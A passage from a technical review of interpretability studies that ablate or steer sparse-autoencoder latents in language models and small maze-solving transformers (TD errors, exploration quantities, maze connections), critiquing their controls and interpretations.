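If the latent is active on one choice in a thousand, the correlation is below 0.1 even when the errors there are huge ($m = 3$). A latent this rare therefore ranks near the bottom almost regardless of what it responds to. Ablating it changes nothing on the other 999 choices, so Llama's play may well stay the same.

The TD latent, by contrast, is probably a large part of what the autoencoder represents. In the Two-Step Task, at most about 30 of the 16,384 latents in a block varied at all. Each of these therefore has to account for a good share of what changes from one choice to the next, and ablating any of the more active ones might hurt Llama's play. A fairer control would be another active latent whose removal changes the activation vector by a similar amount. The researchers don't report how active their control was or how much ablating it changed the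 vector.

The same control does help with the reconstruction error, which their method removes along with the latent. They don't describe passing the unedited baseline through the autoencoder, so some of the difference between it and the ablated Llama may come from that error. But if the control latent is nearly always zero, then ablating it leaves

$$x' = \hat{x} - f_c\,d_c \approx \hat{x},$$

where $f_c$ is the control latent's activation and $d_c$ its decoder direction. This is almost exactly a run with the autoencoder in place and nothing edited. Since the fit to Q-learning held up in that run, the reconstruction error probably doesn't explain why it got worse when the researchers ablated the TD latent. For the loss of points, no such comparison is available.

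### Predicting another learner's moves

In the Grid World, Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal on a 5-by-5 grid. Reaching the goal gave +1 point and ended the episode, and every other step gave −1. The agents explored with random moves that became rarer over the first 15 episodes and then stopped. Llama received the history as text, with sentences such as "You go left", and the researchers measured the probability it assigned to the agent's next move.

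This set-up has two advantages over the Two-Step Task. The reference algorithm generated the transcript, so its values and errors are exactly the agent's, whereas in the Two-Step Task the researchers had to approximate Llama's own learning. The transcript also stays the same however the edit changes Llama's predictions. However, the agents soon take much the same route in every episode, and Llama can predict a repeated route without learning from rewards. A simple look-up model that predicts this way made predictions very similar to Llama's in this grid, so the researchers later built a harder one.

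They checked the role of rewards by changing the prompt. Llama predicted the same moves better with the true rewards than with random ones. Removing the rewards made no difference while the agent was exploring, and lowered the probability of the correct move by at most about 0.07 afterwards. Swapping the plus and minus signs had an even smaller effect, whereas a Q-learner that read the swapped rewards would learn that the goal is bad and ordinary steps are good, and should predict the agent's later moves worse than one that saw no rewards. The prompt also included an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, which may have outweighed the reward values.

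The researchers ablated four latents, each in a different block from block 40 onwards and each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. They say they used more latents here to get stronger effects on behaviour. Setting all four to zero significantly reduced Llama's ability to predict the moves, while ablating the least-correlated latent in each of the same blocks changed the predictions very little. Both edits replaced four blocks' outputs with reconstructions, so the reconstruction error alone probably doesn't explain the drop. However, the control has the same weakness as before.

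The reward-free prompt provides a check on the size of the ablation's effect. A Q-learner that starts with all its values at 0 and never sees a reward has a TD error of 0 at every step, just like a learner whose TD error has been ablated. If the four latents carried only the TD error, ablating them should reduce Llama's performance about as much as deleting the rewards from the prompt does, which is at most about 0.07 in probability. A larger drop would mean the ablation had also damaged something else, such as Llama's ability to continue a familiar route. The researchers plot the drop from the ablation but don't make this comparison.

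Ablating or scaling the TD latents also lowered the later correlations with both Q-values and TD errors. The paper again shows this measure only for the unedited model and the edited TD latents, with no control latents, so it isn't clear that the drop is specific to TD latents.

### The successor representation

The third task extends the idea of a TD error from rewards to places. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table that records how often a learner expects to visit each state in the future, with later visits counting for less:

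$$M(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s') \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(s_t = s')$ is 1 if the learner is in state $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the learner cycles from A to B to C and back to A, with $\gamma = 0.5$. Starting from A, it reaches B after one step, C after two and A again after three. The row for A is therefore about (1.14, 0.57, 0.29). In a table of one-step transitions, that row would be (0, 1, 0), which doesn't show that the learner later reaches C.

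A learner can acquire this table through TD errors. Each error is now a list with one number per state:

$$\delta = \mathbf{1}_{s_t} + \gamma\, M(s_{t+1}, :) - M(s_t, :),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{s_t}$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 for the current state, and $M(s, :)$ is the row for state $s$. The learner adds $\alpha\delta$ to the row for $s_t$. Suppose the table starts at zero and $\alpha = 0.5$. The step from A to B gives an error of (1, 0, 0), and the row for A becomes (0.5, 0, 0). When the walker later steps from C back to A, the error is (0.25, 0, 1), because C now leads to a state with a non-zero row. Information about later visits spreads backwards through the table, much as value spreads from the fruit to the first move in the Two-Step Task.

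### Learning a graph from a list of words

Demircan and colleagues built a hidden graph with 15 nodes in three communities of five. Each node had four neighbours, and two "bottleneck" nodes in each community connected it to the others. The researchers named every node with a common noun, took a random walk through the graph, and showed Llama the resulting list of 401 nouns. At each step, Llama had to predict the next noun. Even a perfect predictor would be right only 25% of the time, because the walk could go to any of four neighbours. Llama reached that ceiling after about 100 steps and averaged 24.3%.

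From about block 20 onwards, a simple classifier could also identify bottleneck nodes from Llama's internal representations, although this information doesn't help predict the next word. The latents were compared with two learners, one that acquired the successor representation through TD errors and one that counted transitions. They matched the successor representation better than the table of transitions (highest $r = 0.62$ against 0.49). They also matched the TD errors far better than a measure of how surprising each transition was under the counted probabilities (0.60 against 0.18). A second similarity measure, which compares whole sets of activations and needs no autoencoder, gave the same ordering.

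This is good evidence about what Llama represents but weaker evidence about how it got there. If $T$ is the table of one-step transition probabilities, then

$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma T)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the table for a walker that never moves on, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. A model could therefore count transitions and compute the successor representation from the counts, with no TD error involved. That makes the edit important, because it might show whether the error signal does any work.

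### Ablating the block-64 latent

The latent that best matched the TD error was in block 64. When the researchers ablated it, Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. They don't report a control ablation for this task, so the drop may come partly from the reconstruction error. This is the only one of the three tasks for which they give the behavioural effect as a number.

The drop in accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% means that the share of Llama's predictions that were real neighbours fell from about 97% to about 76%. The walk picks each of the four neighbours with equal probability, so naming any real neighbour is right a quarter of the time and naming any other node is always wrong.

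The effect this edit would have on a TD learner depends on what the latent carries. If it carried the whole error signal, a learner of the successor representation would learn nothing after the edit and would have to guess among the other 14 nodes, for an accuracy of about 7%. Llama's accuracy stayed far above that. But the error in this task is a list of 15 numbers, and a single latent can hold at most one number at a time. If it held the error for one node, the learner would fail to learn when to expect that node. It could still name one of the other neighbours, which are just as likely to be right, so its accuracy would hardly change. Llama's accuracy lies between these two predictions. The latent may hold something common to all 15 errors while Llama has other sources for the rest, or the edit may have done some general damage.

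Accuracy is also a poor measure of the successor representation in this task. A learner that had only counted transitions, with no successor representation, would still reach 25%. Losing the long-range structure should therefore not lower accuracy, so a fall suggests that the edit disturbed Llama's knowledge of which nodes are neighbours.

The representational results bear more directly on the claim. After the ablation, the latents in later blocks correlated less with the successor representation, and in block 65 the arrangement of the nodes into three communities was distorted. Block 65 comes right after the edit, so any disturbance, including one from the reconstruction error, would be strongest there.

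The correlations with the TD error recovered quickly, while those with the successor representation stayed lower. This is odd because the algorithm uses two rows of the successor-representation table to compute the error for each step, so a learner with a bad table should also compute bad errors. Later blocks may have rebuilt the error from information that the edit didn't touch, a kind of self-repair that also occurs in other ablation experiments.

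### TD learning within a single forward pass

The recovery is less surprising if a transformer runs TD learning through its layers. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a result by Wang and colleagues, who showed that with suitable weights, each layer of a transformer can do one round of TD updates on all the transitions in the prompt. The next layer computes new errors from the updated values and uses them to update the values again.

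In such a network, ablating the error in one layer skips only one round. Suppose the prompt contains a single payment of 1, the value starts at 0, and every layer closes half of the remaining gap. After four layers, the value is 0.94. If a researcher sets the error in the second layer to zero, the error returns in the third layer, where the gap is still 0.5, and the value after four layers is 0.875.

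Llama's weights need not resemble this construction, and in the graph task the successor representation should eventually have caught up as well. But the example shows that the predicted effect of an edit depends on where TD learning happens. A reference algorithm that goes through the transcript one step at a time should fail to learn without its error, while one that repeats its updates from layer to layer should lose only a little from an edit in one block. The second version would better explain both the modest effect in the graph task and the researchers' decision to ablate four latents in the Grid World.

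### The same analyses on Gemma and Qwen

In an appendix, Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on two other open models, Google's Gemma-2-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. They examined the models' behaviour and the correlations of their latents in all three tasks, and the decoding of bottleneck nodes in the graph task. They did not ablate or scale latents in either model, so the evidence that a language model uses its TD latents comes from Llama alone.

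Gemma's and Qwen's results on the Grid World and the graph task closely matched Llama's. In the Two-Step Task, both models played worse than Llama, and the learning algorithms predicted their choices less well. Yet both had latents that correlated with values and TD errors about as strongly as Llama's, so a model can contain such latents without using them well in its play. Ablating the latents in Gemma and Qwen would have been a useful test of whether these models rely on them. If they don't, ablation should change their returns less than it changed Llama's.

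The researchers name two main limits besides the narrow training of their autoencoders. They didn't trace how Llama computes the TD error, for example which attention heads combine the reward and the earlier expectation. They also note that Q-learning matches Llama's behaviour and representations only imperfectly. When a reviewer suggested that Llama might simply look up its best past episode, they responded by comparing behaviour and correlations across models, without using the edits.

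### Later searches for error signals

The closest later studies look for similar signals in other settings rather than repeating the three tasks. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied models that solve problems in writing. They treated a correct final answer as the reward and estimated the chance of success after each paragraph by letting the model finish its answer several times. They used the change in that chance from one paragraph to the next as the TD error. They found small sets of entries in the models' activation vectors that predict the chance of success ("value neurons") and others that predict the TD error ("dopamine neurons").

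Their ablations used stronger controls than the Llama study. In a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, they set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero and measured accuracy on a set of math problems. Averaged over four layers, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. It was 74.6% when they ablated the same share of randomly chosen neurons, and 76.4% when they ablated neurons that were useful for predicting the next token. They also tested factual questions in one of the layers, where accuracy changed by less than four percentage points in either direction. This is evidence that the ablation did not break the model completely, although small errors have more chances to accumulate in a long calculation than in a short factual answer.

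Xu and colleagues ablated value neurons in early layers and found that the dopamine neurons in later layers no longer predicted the TD error. This fits an algorithm that computes errors from values. They didn't test whether the errors in turn change the values, which would be more useful for the question about error signals because TD learning uses errors to update values. They also describe their causal evidence as preliminary, partly because the value neurons overlap with entries that have unusually large activations, and zeroing those might disturb a network for other reasons.

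*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) came closer to distinguishing an error signal that a model uses from one that is merely present. It studied structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure one has just read. After "I gave a book to her", a model becomes more likely to write "to her" again than to switch to "I gave her a book". The effect is larger when the verb in the first sentence usually takes the other structure, as if the model learned more from a larger prediction error.

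Zhou and colleagues averaged Llama-2-13B's activations over prompts with the same verb and structure, and added the resulting vectors to the model's activations on new sentences. They first edited the part of these vectors that encodes a verb's usual preference. Reversing the preference reversed the relation between verbs and the strength of priming, and giving every verb the same extreme preference removed the differences between verbs. The TD experiments lack this kind of directional result. The researchers then looked for an error signal, the mismatch between the verb's preference and the structure it had appeared in. The vectors encoded this error, but the model didn't use it in its later output when the vectors were added unedited. Since adding a vector replaces the original prompt, the model may use the error only while it processes the full text.

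Language-model agents also have a signal that can be read from activations but is hard to control. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a classifier could estimate from an agent's activations how committed it was to its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The length of the reasoning alone gave 0.64. The researchers then edited these activations and counted separately how often the agent's preferred action changed at all and how often it changed to the one they intended. The edits could not reliably produce the intended action. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that the activations are causally irrelevant, because an edit can fail for other reasons.

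## Uncertainty and empowerment latents in an exploration game

A TD error affects a player's choices indirectly, by changing the values the player learns. Uncertainty and empowerment should affect each choice directly, which makes the effect of removing them easier to predict. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, had language models play an exploration game, looked for latents that tracked these two quantities in one of the models, and set those latents to zero.

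### Little Alchemy 2

The player starts with four elements (water, fire, earth and air) and combines two at a time, which can include combining an element with itself. Water and fire, for example, make steam, which joins the player's inventory and can be used in later combinations. With 720 elements, the game has 720 × 721 / 2 = 259,560 possible pairs, but only 3,452 of them, about 1.3%, produce anything. All ten pairs of starting elements work, but success becomes rarer as the inventory grows, so the player has to use the meanings of the elements' names to guess which pairs are worth trying.

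Pan and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and DeepSeek-R1 with records from 29,493 people. The models received the rules, their current inventory and the history of their trials as text, and answered with two elements. Every model except o1 discovered fewer elements than people did, though DeepSeek-R1 came close. Both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write out long reasoning before they answer.

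### Uncertainty and empowerment

Uncertainty measures how rarely the player has tried an element. For element $e$ it is

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}},$$

where $T$ is the total number of trials and $t_e$ is the number of times the player has chosen $e$. With $T = 100$, an element that the player has never used has an uncertainty of 2.15. One use lowers it to 1.52, and 24 uses lower it to 0.43. A player driven by uncertainty prefers elements it has neglected, whatever they are.

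Empowerment measures how many further discoveries an element opens up. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so "human" is far more empowering. A player doesn't know in advance what a pair will make, so the empowerment of combining A and B is an expected value:

$$E(A,B) = P(\text{success}) \sum_i P(\text{result} = i)\, E(i).$$

Suppose a pair has a 50% chance of working and, if it works, an 80% chance of making "human" and a 20% chance of making "alien". Its empowerment is 0.5 × (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 1) = 33.3.

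Pan and colleagues took the empowerment values from a neural network that Brändle and colleagues had built for an earlier study of human players, then adjusted them during each game. A combination that made something new raised the empowerment of its elements, a failure lowered it slightly, and a repeat of a successful combination left it unchanged. The adjusted value therefore reflects both an element's prospects and its recent record, so a latent that only tracked which elements had worked recently would correlate with it to some extent.

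### Estimating what drives the choices

To measure how much each quantity influenced a player, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts which elements the player selects. In outline, such a model has the form

$$\log \frac{P(\text{chosen})}{1 - P(\text{chosen})} = \beta_0 + \beta_E E + \beta_U U.$$

The weights $\beta_E$ and $\beta_U$ are the effects of empowerment and uncertainty, each with the other held fixed. A weight of 0.5 means one extra unit of the quantity multiplies the odds of a choice by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The researchers used a mixed-effects version, which accounts for similarities among trials from the same player.

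People weighed both uncertainty and empowerment, whereas the models that answered without long reasoning relied mainly on uncertainty. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, led the larger models to repeat fewer failed combinations and try more new ones, most of which also failed. This is consistent with the models seeking novelty more while judging an element's prospects only as well as before.

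The regression also serves as the reference algorithm for the edits. If a latent represents empowerment and an edit multiplies it by $k$, the model acts on $kE$ instead of $E$. Since $\beta_E (kE) = (k\beta_E)E$, a regression on the true values should give a weight $k$ times as large. Halving the latent should halve the empowerment weight, and ablating it should reduce that weight to zero. The uncertainty weight should not change in either case.

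The zero point matters less here than it did for the TD error. If an edit gives every element the same uncertainty, uncertainty can no longer affect the choice between them, whatever the shared value is. Clamping the latent at its average should therefore have the same effect on choices as setting it to zero, so researchers can use whichever constant disturbs the model least.

### Matched latents in Llama 3.1 70B

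Pan and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each of the 80 layers (blocks) and looked for the latents that correlated best with uncertainty and empowerment. The best match for uncertainty was in layer 2 ($r = 0.73$), and the best match for empowerment was in layer 72 ($r = 0.55$). A linear fit on each latent would account for about 53% of the variation in uncertainty and 30% in empowerment.

These figures and the ablations come from the January 2025 version of the preprint. In the May 2025 revision, Pan and colleagues moved DeepSeek-R1 from an appendix into the main comparison. They kept the claim that Llama represents uncertainty early and empowerment late, both in that revision and in the version they published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

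Each autoencoder had 8,192 latents, and the search covered about 655,000 candidates in total. With 500 independent trials, the largest of that many chance correlations would be a little over 0.2, well below both matches. But trials in a game aren't independent, because the prompt length, the inventory and the counts in the uncertainty formula all grow together. A latent that only tracked progress through the game could therefore have a correlation with uncertainty much higher than 0.2.

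The autoencoders were also narrow, with exactly as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, so they couldn't give separate directions to more features than that. The researchers used a very small sparsity penalty of $10^{-6}$ because larger values made the reconstruction much worse. A single game may not need many features, but these settings make it more likely that a latent mixes several of them, and ablating such a latent removes them all.

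### Removing the empowerment latent

When the researchers set the empowerment latent to zero, Llama's empowerment weight fell, as the regression predicts. A drop in this particular weight is a more specific prediction than a drop in the number of discoveries.

A fall in the empowerment weight counts as selective only to the extent that the uncertainty weight fell by less. If the edit had made Llama choose at random on a fifth of its trials, both weights would have shrunk by roughly a fifth. Pan and colleagues plot the two weights but don't give their values, so readers have to compare them using the heights of the bars and the width of their error bars.

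Llama's empowerment weight was already small, so it had little room to fall. Suppose it dropped from 0.07 to 0.03, with a standard error of 0.03 each time. The difference of 0.04 would have a standard error of about 0.042, so chance could easily explain it, even though the original weight would differ significantly from zero and the new one would not. Judging the effect therefore requires a direct test of the difference between the two weights, with whole games as the unit, because trials within a game depend on one another.

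The comparison covers the original model, the model with the empowerment latent set to zero, and the model with the uncertainty latent set to zero. It does not include an ablation of an unrelated but equally active latent in layer 72.

Free play also complicates the regression. If the edited model makes different choices, it builds a different inventory, so the regression estimates its weights from a different set of options. Replaying the unedited model's games would avoid this problem.

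### Removing the uncertainty latent

Ablating the uncertainty latent had a much larger effect. Most of Llama's moves became invalid because they named at least one element that wasn't in its inventory. The researchers could not run the regression on these games, because the regression models how a player chooses among the elements it has.

Pan and colleagues interpret the collapse as a sign that uncertainty is essential to Llama's play, but the algorithm predicts a different result. A player with no sense of uncertainty would still know what it owns and make legal moves. It would just stop favouring neglected elements and probably return to familiar ones more often. Its uncertainty weight would be near zero, and its empowerment weight would be unchanged.

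The ablation therefore fails to test the uncertainty hypothesis. Llama may well use this latent to seek out neglected elements, but the ablated model can't name two elements from a list, so the result doesn't show how it would have explored. The result does count against the stronger claim that the latent carries only uncertainty, since removing only uncertainty should have left the moves legal.

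A less disruptive edit might have kept the game going. The researchers could have clamped the latent at its average instead of at zero, since the prediction is the same for any constant. They could also have swapped its activations between a frequently used element in the inventory and a rarely used one. If the latent represents uncertainty, Llama should then shift towards the frequently used element while still making legal moves.

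### What a latent in layer 2 may carry

The uncertainty formula depends on how often the player has chosen an element, and the prompt lists every past choice by name. An element that Llama has chosen 24 times therefore appears at least 24 times in the history, so its uncertainty is roughly an inverse count of those mentions.

A transformer needs little computation to get such a count, because an attention head, the part of a block that brings in information from earlier tokens, can find previous copies of the current word in a single step. By layer 2, the network can have done a few steps like this but hardly any computation to compare options. A latent there that correlates with uncertainty is therefore more likely to represent that the current word has rarely appeared so far than that the element is worth investigating.

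Many other computations may rely on that information. To make a legal move, Llama has to separate the inventory from the history and copy names only from the inventory. If later layers use word repetition to do this, ablating the latent would disrupt the processing of the prompt well before any computation about exploration. The latent's correlation with uncertainty might also come from the four starting elements. They are available from the first trial and will tend to have the highest counts, so a latent that was weaker on "water", "fire", "earth" and "air" than on other names would correlate with uncertainty too.

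Researchers could separate these accounts by changing the text without changing the number of trials. For example, they could add a paragraph to the prompt that mentions "steam" twenty times but describes no trials, which would leave the player's uncertainty about steam unchanged. If the latent's activation still fell, it would be tracking how often the word appears.

### Weakening and strengthening the latents

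In an appendix to the January version, Pan and colleagues tried to improve Llama's play by strengthening both latents, but no setting helped. People and o1 did better at the game, and the researchers took o1's success as a sign that the game requires both uncertainty and empowerment. They tested the uncertainty latent at levels of 0, 0.5, 0.7, 1 and 2, and even small adjustments severely damaged performance. For the empowerment latent, a level of 1.5 kept the number of discoveries closest to the original.

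The meaning of these levels is unclear. If they are scaling factors, 0 ablates the latent and 1 leaves it unchanged, so performance should be best at 1. But the researchers say the disruption grows with the level of the uncertainty edit, which would make ablation the mildest edit. The levels may instead be steering strengths, with 0 meaning no edit, since the researchers also call these interventions "feature steering". If the levels are scaling factors and a factor of 1 did damage, the likely cause is the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

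General damage to the model would also produce a loss in both directions. A more specific prediction of the algorithm is that doubling the latent should double the empowerment weight. The researchers report discoveries for these edits but not the weights. Discoveries are a weak substitute because Llama's empowerment weight was small to begin with, so doubling it might not noticeably change the score.

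Pan and colleagues conclude that the design of traditional language models is the main reason they explore badly. The failed edits barely support this, because a latent can track a quantity even when editing the latent is a poor way to control that quantity. DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance, though it is also a transformer that writes one token at a time. The more obvious difference between it and the traditional models is that it was trained to reason at length before answering.

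### The smaller Llama and the order of the layers

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the latents that best matched uncertainty and empowerment were in layers 7 and 22. The ablations had almost the opposite effects to those in the larger model. Ablating the empowerment latent hardly changed the regression weights and only slightly reduced the number of discoveries. Ablating the uncertainty latent left enough valid play to run the regression, and the uncertainty weight fell substantially, along with performance.

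This is the closest the study comes to the predicted effect of removing uncertainty. But performance fell markedly, so general damage could have caused the result. The appendix also describes the edit loosely, as setting a "layer" to zero. Zeroing a whole layer would be a far larger change than zeroing one latent, and it would not test the matched latent specifically.

Pan and colleagues argue that Llama "thinks too fast", the claim in their paper's title, because latents matching its choices peak in an early layer, before empowerment appears. In the 70B model, however, the match with choices peaks in layer 1, before uncertainty too. By the same reasoning, uncertainty would also come too late to affect the choice, but the regression shows that it is the main influence.

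A latent in an early layer can correlate with Llama's choices even if Llama hasn't yet decided at that layer. If Llama tends to choose elements according to how often it has used them, any latent that counts words will correlate with its choices. Information in layer 72 can still change the move, because Llama computes its next token from the residual stream after layer 80. The fall in the empowerment weight after the ablation, if it holds up, is also evidence of this.

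## Adding and removing maze connections inside a small transformer

When a maze has only one route to its target, every correct step can be predicted, whereas Little Alchemy 2 has no single right move, so removing a latent there can at most change how likely the model is to make certain moves. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to solve such mazes, found latents that represent the openings between neighbouring cells, and switched those latents on and off. If a latent represents the opening between two cells, switching it on should make the model's path run through that opening even when it isn't in the prompt.

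### Mazes as text

The model reads each maze as a list of connections, which are pairs of neighbouring cells with no wall between them. Each connection is four tokens: the first cell, a double arrow, the second cell and a semicolon. The connections come in random order, followed by the start and the target. The model then writes the path one cell at a time until it outputs an end marker.

The training mazes had no loops, so only one route led from the start to the target. Some were 5-by-5 mazes in which every cell was reachable, and others were sparser 6-by-6 mazes. The researchers placed both kinds on a 7-by-7 grid so that every cell name appeared in training.

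Suppose a maze is a single U-shaped corridor through the cells (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (2,1), (1,1) and (0,1), with the start at one end and the target at the other. The correct path has all six cells. The start and target cells are next to each other, with a wall between them, so switching on the latent for that connection should shorten the path to two cells. A damaged model would rarely output this particular shortcut, and a 6-by-6 grid has 60 possible connections, each of which gives a separate prediction.

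Adding a connection to this corridor also creates a loop. If the target were (2,1), both ways around the loop would take three steps, and the forecast would no longer be unique. In other mazes the new connection isn't a shortcut, so the path should stay the same and a latent that does nothing would pass the test. The test is informative only in mazes where the new connection creates a strictly shorter route to the target.

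Removing a connection from a maze without loops is less useful because it splits the maze in two, so either the path stays the same or the target becomes unreachable. A removal can reroute the path only if the maze already has a loop. Spies and colleagues apparently used such mazes, since they describe the inputs for removals as containing an additional connection.

### The two models

The researchers trained many models and studied the best one for each of two ways of representing word order. They nicknamed these two models Stan and Terry.

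| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Position information | learned vector for each position | rotary |
| Parameters | 19.2 million | 19.0 million |
| Blocks | 6 | 6 |
| Attention heads per block | 8 | 4 |
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| First-block heads that collect connections | 3 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Latents per connection | 2, one of them shared | 1 |

Stan adds a learned position vector to each token's residual stream at the start, so the stream mixes the token's identity with its position. Terry uses a rotary method, which introduces position only inside the attention heads, by rotating the vectors they compare.

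In both models, heads in the first block copy information about each connection's two cells into the activation vector of the semicolon that follows. They find the cells by attending one or three tokens back. If the maze is coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's heads attends mainly to the "black" cells and another to the "white" ones, while a third covers cells they miss. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so together the heads can pick up both ends of any connection.

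### Finding the connection latents

The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on each model's residual stream just after the first block. They first looked for latents that differed between mazes with and without a given connection. This worked for some connections but not others, partly because adding a connection can also change the path, which changes the latents related to it.

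They then trained a decision tree for each connection to predict, from the latents at a semicolon, whether the text just before it had named that connection. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests of whether one latent's activation is above some threshold. The training data contained 10,000 examples per connection, half with the connection and half without.

In Terry, a single latent was enough to identify each connection almost perfectly. In Stan, the trees used both a latent specific to the connection and latent 1422, which appeared in the trees for all connections. The researchers call latent 1422 a generic "semicolon" latent. They found the same two-part code when they trained another autoencoder on Stan, so the code probably isn't an accident of one autoencoder training run.

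They tentatively suggest that Stan fails to separate connections fully from positions. This fits the difference between the models, but comparing one model of each type isn't enough to establish it, because Stan and Terry also have different numbers of heads and may differ by chance from their separate training runs.

A comparison with the attention heads supports the two-part code. For Stan, the researchers calculated the direction that the first-block heads should write for each connection and compared it with the decoder directions. The match was excellent only after they subtracted 0.6 times the generic latent's direction from the specific one. They chose 0.6 to maximize the match, so part of the agreement comes from fitting. In a separate test, they replaced each head's output at the semicolon with its average from mazes without the connection. The activation of the connection's latent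 depended on the same heads that had seemed to collect its cells, which is causal evidence about how the model produces the latent.

### Earlier attempts with linear probes

In an earlier study, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023), several of the same researchers had already found the maze layout inside transformers. They trained a linear probe for each side of each cell to predict from a single token's activation vector whether a wall was there. In the best layer of their best model, the probes were more than 90% accurate on average, though the outer walls, which are always present, inflate that figure. The probes became more accurate during training at about the same time as the model got better at solving mazes. The researchers called this suggestive but incomplete evidence that the model uses the layout, and left interventions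 to later work.

Spies and colleagues say that earlier work struggled to change the models' behaviour by intervening along the directions that probes had found. They attribute this to the two-part code in models with learned positions, where moving along the one direction a probe finds also changes the generic latent.

The edits may also have failed because of their location. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained their probes on the token that marks the start of the path, while the connection latents are at the semicolons. A probe can decode the layout from a token even if later blocks don't use that token's copy of it. If the failed edits used those probes, they may have changed such a copy and left the original intact.

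### The edits and their success rates

To add a connection, Spies and colleagues set its latent to its highest value in a small dataset. To remove one, they set the latent to zero. They made each edit at every semicolon and tested it on 200 examples per connection. A connection missing from the text has no semicolon of its own, so adding one requires choosing where else to make the edit. For removals, editing every semicolon was little different from editing only the connection's own, because the latent is almost always exactly zero at the others.

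An appendix describes the main edits differently, as using activations calculated from the altered maze, which would make them closer to interchange interventions. The appendix also tests a fixed value of 10 for every added connection, which mostly worked less well. For the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), this value is more than twice the latent's highest recorded activation in Terry (4.7) but below the highest in Stan (12.0). The later blocks therefore seem to respond to how active the latent is, not just to whether it is on.

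An edit counted as successful if the model then behaved as though the connection had been added or removed, according to the edit. The researchers scored only examples that the model had solved correctly before the edit. In one example from Terry, they switched on latent 250, which represents the connection between (1,2) and (1,3), and the model's path changed to the one for the altered maze.

The paper plots the success rate for each connection. Its text reports that in Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases and removing one never worked. In Terry, adding also worked more often than removing.

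The 35% success rate is fairly strong evidence about the latent, because the edit has to redirect the path through one particular opening out of dozens, and random damage would rarely do that. By contrast, the TD-error ablations in Llama lowered scores, which damage can also do. Most of the edits in Stan still failed, so editing the latent alone doesn't reliably control the connection. This may be partly because the edit leaves the generic latent at whatever value it has at each semicolon.

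### Checking the reconstruction

The method replaces the original activations with the edited reconstruction, so reconstruction error could affect the results. Spies and colleagues ran the models with unedited reconstructions and report that the behaviour stayed the same. The average token-prediction error was also unchanged to two decimal places, at 8.18 for Terry and 6.35 for Stan. The same check gave a much worse result for the robot-control model OpenVLA.

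The average error is a crude measure, though. Replacing activations with zeros raised it only from 8.18 to 8.52 in Terry, compared with 6.35 to 8.61 in Stan. If this is the usual loss, $-\log P$ of the correct token, guessing evenly among 49 cells and a few markers would give a loss of about 4. The average therefore probably includes a lot of text the models never learned to predict, such as the randomly ordered connections. For Terry, the share of mazes solved with an unedited reconstruction would be a more sensitive check.

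### Why adding works better than removing

The researchers' main finding is that switching a connection on works better than switching it off. The evidence for this comes from Terry. The comparison is uninformative for Stan because mazes with an additional connection were longer than any in its training, and Stan couldn't solve them even without an edit.

Spies and colleagues suggest that the transformer may rely more on the presence of connections than on their absence. This explanation is incomplete, because if Terry relies on a connection's latent being active, switching that latent off should work well. Either Terry also gets information about the connection from somewhere else, or switching a latent on differs from switching it off in some other way.

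Adding and removing a connection differ in how much they change. In a maze with 24 connections, adding one activates its latent at 24 semicolons, at the highest value on record. Removing one changes the latent at a single semicolon, from an ordinary value to zero. An added connection is therefore present at whichever semicolon later heads attend to. A fairer comparison would add the connection at one semicolon, at a typical value. If the success rate then fell to the level for removals, the asymmetry would come from the design of the edits and not from how Terry represents mazes.

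The model may also recover a removed connection from the prompt. Removing the latent leaves the connection's two cell tokens in place, one and three tokens before the semicolon, and later blocks can still read them. Nothing in the prompt contradicts an added connection, because the prompt lists only open connections and never mentions walls. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a head in one of their models that attends mainly to cells one step away along open routes. If Terry has a similar head, it could get the connection from the cell tokens, which an edit at the semicolons doesn't change.

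Any of Terry's five blocks after the edit could also rebuild a removed connection at the semicolon by copying the two cells again, as the first block did. This self-repair would produce the same asymmetry, because it would restore a connection that the text contains, but there is no obvious reason it would erase one that was added.

Finally, the trees may have missed some latents that encode the connection. A decision tree stops once it can classify the examples, so if two latents carry the same information, it may use only one. Setting that one to zero leaves the other active, whereas raising one latent to its maximum may be enough to add the connection. Spies and colleagues report that the most common latents in both models were more spread out and harder to interpret than the connection latents, so other latents could well carry some of the information. A simple test is to exclude the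 chosen latent and train a new tree on the rest. If the new tree still identifies the connection, the first tree missed at least one latent that carries information about it.

Similar tests could distinguish the other two explanations. After zeroing the latent, a researcher could check whether a decision tree can still detect the connection at the same semicolon in later blocks. If it can, the later blocks have rebuilt the connection. If it can't, and Terry's path still uses the connection, the information probably comes from the cell tokens. The researchers trained autoencoders on several later layers of Terry while choosing the autoencoders' settings, but they report edits only at the first block. Until someone runs these tests, a failed removal in Terry is only weak evidence that the latent is unimportant.

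### More connections than the model can read

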